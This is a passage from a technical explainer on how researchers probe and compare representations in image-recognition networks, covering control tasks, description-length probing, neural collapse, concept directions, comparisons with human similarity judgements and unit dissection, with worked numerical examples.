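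Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check on probe accuracy, and say that a low value leaves the source of the score unclear. Other researchers have objected to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task is too unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best way to solve it is to memorise the words and guess the most common label for unfamiliar ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe scored 74.48% on the random labels, making it the least selective of the probes compared, although another measure had ranked it the most selective. The objection behind both seems essentially right to me, because a vector that identifies the word already contains what the control task needs, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

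A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model's internal states to predict whether copying a state into another run will lead to the right answer. Copying works more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones. The equivalent for pictures would be to shuffle the labels "dog" and "cat" among photographs with the same kind of background.

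Hewitt and Liang's own control needs more adjustment, because it assigns random labels to words, which recur, and photographs hardly ever do. If each photograph had its own random label, a probe would learn nothing it could apply to new photographs. The control needs to assign random labels to something that recurs across photographs, such as a breed.

### One hundred breeds in two random groups

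Suppose someone sorts 100 dog breeds at random into two groups of 50 and trains a probe to predict a breed's group from an encoder's activation vectors. The training set has one photograph of each of 80 breeds, 40 from each group. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the encoder has one unit for each breed, with value 1 for that breed and 0 for all others.

As in the two-unit example, one training step gives each known breed's unit a weight of +½ or −½, depending on its group, so every new photograph of a known breed gets a score on the correct side of zero. The units for the other 20 breeds were at zero in every training picture, so their weights stay at zero and the probe does no better than chance on those breeds.

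Suppose we replace the random groups with 50 dog breeds and 50 cat breeds, and add one unit whose value is +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. All 80 training pictures push this unit's weight in the same direction, so it reaches 80 × ½ = 40.

| Grouping | Weight on the shared unit | Score for a new photograph of a known breed | Score for a held-out breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | none | ±0.5, correct | 0, a guess |
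| Dogs and cats | 40 | ±40.5, correct | ±40, correct |

Both probes are right about every new photograph of a known breed. Only the held-out breeds tell them apart.

This can happen in a real encoder even without separate units. If photographs of each breed form a compact cluster in activation space, the probe has to sort only 80 clusters, far fewer than the 2,049 points that a hyperplane can label in any way. The probe can therefore fit labels assigned to breeds by coin toss, like those assigned to pictures at the beginning of this section. New photographs of a known breed land near the old ones and get the same label.

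Testing a probe on held-out photographs shows whether it can handle new pictures of the breeds it was trained on. To test whether a classifier represents what a poodle and a wolfhound share as dogs, researchers need to train the probe on some breeds and test it on others. Hermann and Lampinen similarly trained networks to name colours and tested them on shapes and textures absent from the training images. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the probe also can do no better than chance on words absent from its training data.

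The random grouping remains useful as a control, because its accuracy on held-out breeds should average 50%. The accuracy of a single run can be far from 50%. The representation of an unfamiliar terrier may be close to those of the known terriers, so that the probe gives it their label, which is right half the time. If all photographs of a breed get the same label, the accuracy over 20 held-out breeds typically varies by about 11 percentage points from one random grouping to another, so the researcher needs to repeat the experiment with many groupings.

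A probe can succeed on held-out breeds for other reasons. It may rely only on their resemblance to breeds it was trained on, so leaving out all the terriers would be a harder test than leaving out a random selection. If most of the dogs are outdoors and most of the cats are on sofas, a probe that detects backgrounds will also work on new breeds. Matched pairs help with this problem. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) probed systems that answer questions about pictures for signs that an answer did not depend on the picture. It paired answers to slightly reworded questions about the same image, so that neither the image nor the topic could reveal the label. It also trained a simple classifier on the words of the answers alone, which did consistently worse than probes that compared the two members of a pair. For dogs and cats, one could pair photographs taken in the same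 places and train a second classifier on the backgrounds alone.

### How much data the probe needs

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it was to achieve. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. They imagine that Alice has the activation vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. If both have the same trained probe, Alice needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability $p$. That is about 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 1 bit for a probability of 0.5. But Bob does not start out with the probe, so the total must also include the bits he needs to obtain it.

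In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block of $t_1$ labels goes without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and train again on the larger set. With $K$ possible labels, $S-1$ further blocks, and $\theta_i$ for the probe's weights after the labels up to $t_i$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

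For 1,000 photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives each remaining label a probability of 0.9, encoding the other 900 takes 137 bits, for a total of 237. Labels assigned by coin toss would take at least 1,000 bits on average, because training on earlier labels would not help the probe predict later ones.

The other version sends the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution $\alpha$ of likely weights, and training produces a distribution $\beta$:

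$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The first term is the length of the code for the weights, and it measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$. The second is the length of the code for the labels once Bob has the weights.

Voita and Titov measured description length in two ways on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a nonlinear probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random part-of-speech labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code needed 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. In the other method, training could also remove unneeded units from the probe. It kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real task, and 214 and 137 for the random one. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random task in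 eight, but the description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

The method also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with ELMo's first layer and 95.7% with a version whose upper layers had random weights, but the online code was about 50% longer for the random version.

Researchers can use the online code on images without changing it, because it needs only an ordinary probe trained on growing portions of the data. The version that sends the weights needs more care. Blier and Ollivier found that it compressed labels poorly on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, according to Voita and Titov, who suspect that the particular technique was the cause.

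For the breeds, description length is a weaker test than holding some breeds out. A random division of 100 breeds into two equal groups takes about 96 bits to specify, while the labels of 10,000 photographs take 10,000 bits without a probe. If the encoder separates breeds well, a probe can learn the random grouping from a few photographs of each breed and compress the remaining labels almost as well as it would for dogs and cats.

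### Information that a given probe can use

Alain and Bengio noted that a later layer cannot contain more information about the label than an earlier one, yet probes can extract it more easily from the later layer. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information in a way that lets processing increase it. In their example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original by the standard definition, because unlimited computation could recover the text. But a reader without the key learns nothing from the message until it is decrypted.

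The definition begins with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about the label $Y$ given the vector $X$ is the lowest average cost that any member of the family can achieve, and usable information is the reduction in that cost compared with predicting without the vector:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

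With equal numbers of dogs and cats, the best predictor that doesn't see the vector has an average log loss of 1 bit per picture. If the best linear probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.15 bits, so the linearly usable information is about 0.85 bits. If we allow every possible predictor, not only linear ones, the usable information equals the mutual information between the vector and the label.

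Xu and colleagues developed this as a general theory and include images among their examples, so it applies to vision without being adapted from language. The theory also makes explicit that "decodable" always means decodable by some family of probes. They prove that one can estimate the quantity from a sample, with an error bound that grows with the complexity of the probe family.

The definition of usable information doesn't specify which pictures to average over, and the result depends on that choice. For new photographs of known breeds, a random grouping of the breeds could have nearly a full bit of linearly usable information, just like the division into dogs and cats. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which counts only what the vector adds to some other variable. If that variable were the background,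 the measure would show how much a probe can learn about the animal beyond what the background already predicts.

### When a linear probe finds nothing

A linear probe can also score low when the activations fully determine the category. Suppose dogs form two clusters at opposite corners of a square in activation space, and cats form two at the other corners, the same arrangement that no line could separate in the four-picture example. A linear probe can get at most three of the four clusters right, which is 75% accuracy if the clusters are equally large. A probe with one hidden layer could separate them without error.

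*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A stone's colour depends on the combination of its owner and whose turn it is, which a weighted sum of the two cannot compute. The linear probes for colour therefore did poorly even though the network held the information.

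The same could happen with object categories, since nothing guarantees that an encoder divides animals the way people do. Lee and colleagues also list a result in which DINOv2's last layer represents handwritten digits by their closeness to central points rather than by single directions. A linear probe may still separate digits arranged this way, but the arrangement means that a category can have an orderly representation without having its own direction.

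A nonlinear probe can find some properties that a linear probe misses, but Hewitt and Liang's results show that it needs the controls even more. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with easy and difficult features, nonlinear probes recovered the difficult feature hardly better than linear ones did, which makes it more likely that the network had largely discarded that feature. Even then, a failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, at this layer and with this much data, did not find the property.

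Holding out breeds can also produce a false negative. In the invented example, the shared unit's weight was 80 times that of any single breed because 80 breeds contributed to it. With one breed of dog and one of cat, it would be only twice as large. In a real encoder, a probe trained on so few breeds might rely mostly on features specific to them. The training set needs enough varied breeds to make the shared property the easiest solution.

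### What a well-controlled probe supports

Suppose a linear probe for dogs correctly classifies new photographs of breeds left out of its training, including breeds unlike the others, and photographs whose backgrounds don't reveal whether a dog is present. Suppose also that the same probe does much worse on the untrained network, and that probes for random groupings fall to chance on the held-out breeds. We can then reasonably conclude that the activation vectors of varied dogs share something that a weighted sum can pick out, and that training made it easier to pick out.

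How closely the property a probe detects matches the category "dog" depends on the non-dog pictures used to train it. A probe trained only on dogs and cats may have found a property that wolves, foxes and stuffed toys also have, so the test should include them. The property may also be a collection of cues, such as fur and collars, in which case the probe would classify an unfamiliar breed with either one as a dog. Whether the direction that works for photographs also works for drawings is a separate question about how the encoder arranges its vectors.

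A probe also does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied two systems that each interpret and generate images. They used probes to decode spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but found no direction there whose removal specifically harmed spatial reasoning.

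## How a network arranges its categories

A linear probe's accuracy shows whether a flat boundary can separate dogs from cats, but not whether dogs lie closer to wolves than to trucks, or whether the change from a dog to a horse has the same direction in drawings as in photographs. To find out, researchers measure distances and angles between activation vectors. For angles they use the cosine, $\cos(a,b) = a\cdot b/(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

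### What distances add to probe accuracy

Suppose a network sorts pictures into four classes, husky, wolf, truck and van, and gives every picture in a class the same activation vector. The table shows two possible arrangements of these vectors.

| Class | Related classes close | All classes equally far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Wolf | (2, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Truck | (−2, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
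| Van | (−2, 0, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |

In the left-hand column, the husky is 2 units from the wolf and about 4.2 units from the truck and the van. In the right-hand column, every pair is about 2.8 units apart.

A linear probe can separate the animals from the vehicles in both columns, since only the animals have a positive first number. It can also separate huskies and trucks from wolves and vans, a grouping that makes no sense, by using the sum of the second and third numbers in the left column and the second number alone in the right. Accuracy is 100% in all four cases, but the distance from the best boundary to the nearest categories on each side varies. In the left column it is 2 units for animals against vehicles but only 0.7 for the senseless grouping. In the right column it is 1 unit for both.

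### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) report in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* that ordinary training pushes networks towards the right-hand arrangement. They trained three types of convolutional network on seven image collections, including ImageNet, and continued long after the networks had labelled almost every training image correctly. Training still changes the weights at that stage because the correct label's probability never quite reaches 1, so it can still rise.

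The researchers call what happens next neural collapse. Let $\mu_k$ be the average last-layer activation vector for the training images of class $k$, measured from the average over all classes. As training went on, four things happened together:

1. The vectors of each class drew in towards their class mean, so the spread within classes became tiny compared with the distances between them.
2. The class means approached equal lengths, with the same angle between every pair.
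3. The classification head's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The network's answer came to be the class whose mean was nearest.

The size of the angle follows from the second point. Let $u_k$ be the class means scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine that every pair shares. The means add up to zero because they are measured from their own average, and since they have equal lengths, the $u_k$ add up to zero as well. With $C$ classes,

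$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_k u_k \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_k \lVert u_k\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} u_j\cdot u_k = C + C(C-1)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so no set of $C$ such vectors can have a lower average cosine. The classes are therefore as far apart as equal angles allow. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the cosine is about −0.001, so the vectors are almost at right angles.

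The fourth point follows from the second and third. For an activation vector $h$, measured from the same average,

$$\lVert h-\mu_k\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot\mu_k + \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if the means have equal lengths. The nearest mean is then the one with the largest $h\cdot\mu_k$, and its class also has the highest score when the head's weights are proportional to the means.

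*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) summarises later theoretical work that explains why training has this tendency. This work treats the last-layer vectors as variables that training can set freely, and proves under various assumptions that the best values are collapsed ones. Roughly, spread within a class doesn't reduce the error, and two class means that lie close together make it harder to give one class a much higher score than the other. The proofs don't depend on the images, so the result is the same whether two labels stand for huskies and wolves or for huskies and vans.

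With four classes, the cosine is −1/3. In the right-hand column of the table, the husky and the wolf have a dot product of −1 and squared lengths of 3, which gives −1/3, and every other pair has the same cosine. In the left-hand column, the cosine is 0.6 for husky and wolf and −0.8 for husky and truck. The average over the six pairs is also −1/3, so the similarity between categories appears only in how the pairs differ from that average. Full collapse removes those differences. The network would still have a compact, distinct state for huskies, but the distances would no longer show that a husky is more like a wolf than like a van. Papyan and colleagues also conclude that the network has no tendency to confuse any two classes more than any other two.

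A probe would not reveal the loss, because it can separate any grouping of the classes in a fully collapsed layer, much as it could separate the random groups of breeds.

How closely real networks approach this end state depends partly on whether one measures training images or new ones. Papyan and colleagues measured the spread within classes on training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, report that a ResNet-18's vectors for CIFAR-10's test images do not collapse in the same way. They also describe cases in which more collapse on the training images went with worse results on new ones. Other researchers cited by Yang and colleagues found that collapse extends to new images and even to new classes. The nearest-mean rule also held increasingly well on test images, but it is a weaker condition than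 collapse, since an image's vector only has to be closer to one mean than to the others.

In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, training past the point of zero error raised test accuracy by a median of only about 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 50.1% for VGG but fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet.

### Structure that survives collapse

Yang and colleagues tested whether a layer that seems to have collapsed still reflects differences between images with the same label. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs with little in common, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the usual measures, the last layer collapsed into five groups. But within the group for airplanes and dogs, airplanes were closer to other airplanes than to dogs, even after 1,000 passes through the training images.

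To see how much of the original division remained, the researchers used t-SNE, a method that plots many-dimensional points on a flat map, keeping close neighbours together where possible. They split each of the five groups into two clusters on this map and trained a linear probe with the clusters as its labels. On new images, the probe's predictions matched the ten original classes more than 93% of the time, about as often as those of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The probed network had never received a label that distinguished an airplane from a dog. However, the researchers had to supply the number of clusters, and they matched clusters to class names in whichever way gave the best score.

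This experiment shows that images with the same label can remain different in the network's representation. A husky and a wolf have different labels, so we also need to know whether similarities can remain across labels. In an experiment closer to that case, Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two, so that some airplanes had one label and some had another. Under full collapse, all twenty class means would be equally far apart. Early in training, the vectors instead formed ten clusters, one for each original class. By the end, the two halves of a class had moved apart but were still closer to each other than to other classes.

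Random halves of a class are as alike as two classes could be, so this is the easiest case for similarity to survive. Huskies and wolves differ in ways that help a network tell them apart, and the experiment doesn't show how much of their similarity would remain. The result also depends on the network. Yang and colleagues found surviving structure within the merged classes for ResNet and DenseNet but not for VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings.

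### Natural and arbitrary groupings

Yang and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of CIFAR-100 superclasses: the 20 official ones, each of which joins five similar classes, and randomly composed ones. The original classes were much easier to separate with the random superclasses. With the official ones, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles, though both stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs overlapped with lobsters.

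Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, studied this contrast with larger images. They took 13 superclasses from ImageNet, each with four subclasses that share some visual features, and trained networks on the superclass labels alone. For comparison, they randomly assigned the same 52 subclasses to 13 groups of four. They then clustered the activation vectors of new images within each superclass and compared the clusters with the true subclasses. Their main measure, adjusted mutual information, is 0 when the agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

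In both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the natural superclasses had low scores, though above zero, while the random superclasses had much higher ones, especially towards the end of the network. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that if the members of a class share few visual features, the simplest solution may be to learn separate features for each subclass and map them all to the same label. When the members look alike, the network can use features common to all of them.

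A network that learns separate features for each subclass has no category-level representation of the class, as in the earlier example of fur and collars. The low scores for natural superclasses are some evidence, though not strong, that a network trained on a natural category forms a representation its varied members share. A clustering program finds only the largest differences between images, so breeds might be easy to tell apart in the vectors even if pose or background varied more and determined the clusters.

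In a ResNet-50 trained on the random superclasses, the accuracy of linear probes for the subclasses rose almost steadily with depth, whereas the clustering scores went up and down between neighbouring layers. Vision transformers had lower peak clustering scores than ResNet-50. Training the same network again from different random weights usually gave a similar clustering score but quite different clusters, so the clusters in one network may be specific to that training run. The last layers of the networks trained on random superclasses were an exception, as their clusters were similar from run to run.

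### The same change in photographs and sketches

Clusters depend on where images lie in activation space. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) instead examines concept directions, the directions in which activations shift when one property of a picture changes, for example from dog to horse. The same change can occur in several regimes, which are visually distinct ways a concept can appear, such as photographs and sketches. If an encoder represents the difference between dogs and horses independently of style, the direction from dog to horse should be much the same in every regime.

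A photograph of a dog has no exact counterpart that shows a horse and is otherwise identical. The researchers therefore paired dogs with horses from the same regime, choosing partners so that the total distance between their activation vectors was as small as possible. Subtracting the dog's vector from the horse's gives a difference vector $\Delta_k$ for each pair. To test one pair, they averaged the difference vectors of all the others, written $\hat v_{-k}$, and took the cosine between this average and the pair's own difference. The mean over the $n$ pairs in regime $S$ is the regime's direction consistency:

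$$\mathrm{DC}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\big(\Delta_k,\ \hat v_{-k}\big).$$

To compare two regimes, they took the average difference $\hat v_S$ from one and measured its cosine with each of the $n'$ differences $\Delta'_t$ in the other:

$$\mathrm{DC}(S,S') = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{t=1}^{n'}\cos\big(\Delta'_t,\ \hat v_S\big).$$

Suppose a layer has two units and each regime has two pairs. In photographs, the differences from dog to horse are (4, 1) and (4, −1), whose cosine is 15/17, or about 0.88. In sketches they are (1, 4) and (−1, 4), which have the same cosine, so both regimes have a clear concept direction. But the average difference for photographs is (4, 0), and its cosines with the two sketch differences are 0.24 and −0.24, so the consistency across regimes is zero. This encoder represents the change from dog to horse in unrelated directions for photographs and sketches. If the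 sketch differences had been (2, 1) and (2, −1), the consistency would have been 0.89.

Sonthalia and colleagues call the average consistency within regimes local linearity and the average across regimes global linearity. They compared each value with a baseline from randomly chosen pairs of images, using a strict significance test corrected for the number of comparisons. Fragmentation, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of cross-regime comparisons that do not exceed this baseline.

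The researchers tested the final activation vectors of 46 encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP models, three generations of DINO, networks trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and networks trained with labels. The ten changes covered number, age, object identity and seven attributes such as cleanliness. The tests for number used four separate kinds of image: handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

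Within regimes, 99.1% of 2,530 tests found a concept direction, and the rate was at least 97.8% for every type of change. Across regimes, only 52.2% of 13,984 tests found one. The table breaks down the cross-regime result. Its last column uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 if ranking the encoders by local and by global linearity gives the same order, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Change | Cross-regime tests above the baseline | Agreement between local and global rankings (τ) |
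|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| Young to old | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Ancient to modern | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| Bright to dark | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| Ripe to unripe | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| Two to three | 46.9% | 0.68 |
| Cooked to raw | 44.7% | 0.51 |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% | 0.52 |

The overall figure of 52.2% gives most weight to changes with many regimes, because ten regimes produce 90 comparisons and four produce 12. The unweighted average of the ten rows is 67%.

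Object identity had the highest rate, with a shared direction found in 99.3% of tests, or all but four of 552 (12 comparisons for each of 46 encoders). The pictures came from PACS, a collection with four styles that include photographs and sketches. Sonthalia and colleagues think the rate is high because a horse keeps its shape when the style changes. For number and cleanliness, the regimes differ in subject matter, and three raised fingers have little in common with a handwritten 3. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the table well, since the visible signs of age also stay much the same.

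The result is encouraging evidence of category-level representations, but it covers only one pair of animals, and a single cue that survives in every style, such as long legs, could produce a shared direction. A weak direction can also pass the test. In a large vision transformer trained with labels, the change from two to three passed four of its twelve cross-regime tests with values of only 0.03 to 0.05, compared with 0.45 to 0.59 within regimes. Small effects are easier to detect with more pictures, and the researchers had about 151 per animal and style but only 30 per regime for each value of an attribute such as cleanliness.

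A CLIP model passed all twelve cross-regime tests on the change from two to three, with values from 0.08 to 0.29, and a SigLIP model reached 0.17 to 0.54. For each of the ten changes, encoders with stronger directions within regimes also tended to have stronger shared directions. These encoders differ in size, data and training task, and Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim that one kind of linearity causes the other.

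They also tested whether a shared direction is useful by taking it from one regime and using it as a probe in another. They used five labelled images per class from the new regime to find the midpoint. For number, cleanliness and sunniness, this worked better in encoders with higher global linearity. A direction learned from digits, for example, could then help to sort pictures of fingers.

Singer and colleagues found that later layers of VGG-16 arranged drawn and photographed objects differently. This is consistent with the high score for dogs and horses, because the two styles can share a weak direction even if most of the arrangement changes between them.

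### Comparing a network's distances with people's

Singer and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. In this method, a researcher measures how differently one system represents the two images in each pair, does the same for another system, and correlates the two lists of numbers. Because the method compares only the pattern of differences, it can relate a layer of 4,096 units to a brain scan or to people's ratings without matching individual units to anything in the scan or ratings.

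For husky, wolf, truck and van, the list has six distances. Suppose people rate the two animals as close, the two vehicles as equally close, and the other four pairs as equally far apart. The left-hand arrangement in the first table would correlate perfectly with these ratings. The correlation for the right-hand arrangement would be undefined, because its six distances are identical.

An odd-one-out task gathers similarity judgments one choice at a time. People see three images and pick the one least like the other two. For a network, the researcher computes the dot product of each pair of activation vectors, finds the pair with the largest value, and counts the remaining image as the odd one out. If related classes are close together, so that husky and wolf have a dot product of 3 and each has −4 with the truck, the truck is the odd one out. If all classes are equally far apart and every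 dot product is −1, the result is a tie.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects with 20 million choices simulated from the last layer of VGG-16 before its classification head. The object similarities derived from the two sets of choices correlated at 0.55, which suggests moderate agreement. To explain this agreement, the researchers described each object by its scores on a small set of dimensions fitted to predict the choices. They needed 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

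Two raters judged whether each dimension was visual, such as "round" or "green", or semantic, such as "food", without knowing whether it came from people or a network. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though more weakly in CLIP. Even dimensions that seemed to match often covered different things. For example, the network's closest counterpart to the human animal dimension had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons, so a correlation of 0.55 overstates how similar their categories are.

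People may also judge similarity using what they know about objects, and Mahner and colleagues point out that human vision might rely on visual properties when it first recognises something. So the comparison shows a difference between networks and human concepts more clearly than one between networks and human vision.

A network's agreement with people seems to depend partly on the dimensions it shares with other networks. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* breaks down the activations of 162 models into dimensions and measures how often each recurs in other models. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The more widely shared dimensions were also more closely tied to differences between categories.

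These results don't show at which level of category the disagreement arises. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected human choices for three types of triplet. Some contained broadly different things, some contained things from a single category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. The researchers scored a range of encoders on how often each matched the most common human answer, then trained the encoders further to imitate human judgements and scored them again.

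| Triplets | Original encoders | After further training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundaries | 82.0–93.7% for classifiers and encoders that match images with captions, lower for others | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Classifiers and encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, found category boundaries about as reliably as people did. CapPa, an encoder that learns by generating captions, reached only 70.4% before the further training. For broadly different categories, a standard vision transformer trained with labels scored 36.1%, hardly better than guessing. The best original encoder was DINOv2, which learns without labels. This is roughly what we would expect from neural collapse, because training on labels rewards a network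 for separating classes but not for keeping related ones together.

Collapse cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the distances in this transformer still reflected some similarities. It placed lizards near certain plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background. After the further training, lizards moved closer to other animals.

Muttenthaler and colleagues produced the judgements for this training with a "teacher", a large existing encoder whose activation vectors they had transformed linearly to fit human choices. The teacher was 61.7% accurate on choices that were not used to fit it. The maximum for any model is about 66.7%, because people disagree with each other. A linear transformation can stretch some directions and shrink others, but it can't add information about a picture, so the teacher's original vectors must already have contained much of what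 it needed to match people. A category such as "animal" can be decodable from an encoder and still have little influence on the distances between its vectors.

The new arrangement improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of encoder and image collection when a probe learned each class from a single labelled picture. After the further training, the encoders matched people's majority answer on broadly different categories more often than people agreed with one another. Individual people vary around a majority answer, so this does not mean that the encoders understood the categories better than people do.

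### Objects that look like animals

In most pictures, whatever looks like an animal is one. Bracci and colleagues separated appearance from category by using lookalike objects, such as a cow-shaped mug. In a part of the human visual cortex that responds to objects, the activity for lookalikes resembled the activity for animals more than the activity for ordinary objects. Deep networks instead grouped the lookalikes with objects. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) describes these results.

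People know that the mug is a mug. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) recorded electrical activity in the brain and found that the earliest responses to lookalikes closely resembled those to real animals. Activity that reflected what the objects really were came later and was weaker.

Duyck and colleagues trained networks in different ways to find the source of the difference. Their test set had 33 animals, 33 lookalikes and 33 ordinary objects. They used representational similarity analysis to compare each network's distances with two ideal patterns, one that groups the lookalikes with the animals and one that groups them with the objects. The table shows the correlations for AlexNet's last layer after ordinary ImageNet training and after various kinds of further training.

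| Further training | Lookalikes with animals | Lookalikes with objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Lookalikes labelled as objects | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Animate against inanimate, no lookalikes | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Faces, bodies and objects | 0.01 | 0.48 |

AlexNet grouped the lookalikes with animals, as people do, only when its training labelled them as animals. Duyck and colleagues also tested networks that favour shape over texture, networks trained on categories that matter in everyday life, networks with feedback connections, and networks whose training involved language, but none of these grouped the lookalikes with animals. The researchers suggest that people do so because they grow up with toys and pictures that stand for animals. The experiments show that such experience would be enough to produce this grouping in a network, but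 they don't show that it is the cause in people.

The networks have the better arrangement if objects are grouped by what they are, since a cow-shaped mug is not an animal. A category-level representation of animals should be absent for such a mug, and the ordinary AlexNet's distances are consistent with that. But the mug might be placed among the objects for superficial reasons, such as its glazed surface, its handle or its lack of fur, and a network that took little account of overall shape would not represent the resemblance to a cow that people see at once. Networks trained to favour shape kept the same grouping, which counts against texture as the only explanation but doesn't rule out the shapes of parts such as the handle.

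Better-matched pictures could narrow this down. In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) tested people with "visual anagrams", images that look like one thing one way up and another when turned. Turning an image could change whether people saw something animate while keeping nearly all its lower-level features the same. They conclude that human vision represents animacy itself. These images would test networks more strictly than mugs do, because turning an image doesn't change its colours or textures.

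## Single units and learned features that respond to categories

The directions and distances in the previous section involve every number in an activation vector. A category might also have a simpler representation, such as a single unit that becomes active for dogs and for nothing else. Such a unit would be easy to inspect, and a researcher could remove it to see whether the network still recognizes dogs. Researchers have looked for such units in many networks, and more recently for features that a second network extracts from combinations of units.

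### Comparing units with labelled regions

Since a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, studies of single units treat all the copies as one unit. Each unit therefore produces a grid of activations, its activation map, which shows where in the picture it responds most strongly. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used these maps to label units automatically. They combined several collections of pictures in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Their method has four steps:

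1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the unit's activation map for each one.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the region where the unit exceeds the threshold.
4. Measure how well the marked regions match the labelled regions for each concept.

The measure in the last step is intersection over union (IoU). If $M_k(x)$ is the region that unit $k$ marks in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region that people labelled as concept $c$, then

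$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|},$$

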